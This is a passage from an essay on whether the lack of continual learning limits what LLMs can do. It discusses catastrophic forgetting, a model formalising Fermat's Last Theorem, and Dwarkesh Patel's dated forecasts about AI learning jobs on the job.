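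Developers could also build systems that keep changing their weights. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has an incentive to be optimistic because he has founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, but his view is still a reason not to assume that forgetting can't be solved.

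The argument that an AI system cannot do some jobs because it does not keep learning is better than most, because it would not also rule out brains, which change as people learn. A person who could form no new memories would struggle in any job that depends on knowing colleagues and customers.

A person who could not learn on the job might still do excellent work on a problem that takes a day or two. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* argues that LLMs would transform the economy even without learning on the job, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. Patel's argument about continual learning is therefore strongest for jobs that depend on months of accumulated experience,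 and has little bearing on work that fits into a single session.

Patel specifies what would refute his argument, and by when, better than almost any other critic in the table. He gives even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. He gives the same odds that by 2032 AI will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. For example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

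His claim is *standing*. He expects developers to solve the problem, so he is forecasting timing, which critics have often got right, rather than claiming that LLMs can never do something. An early sign that he was too cautious would be if agents' experience consistently improved their final results, and not just their speed, over months of work for the same employer.
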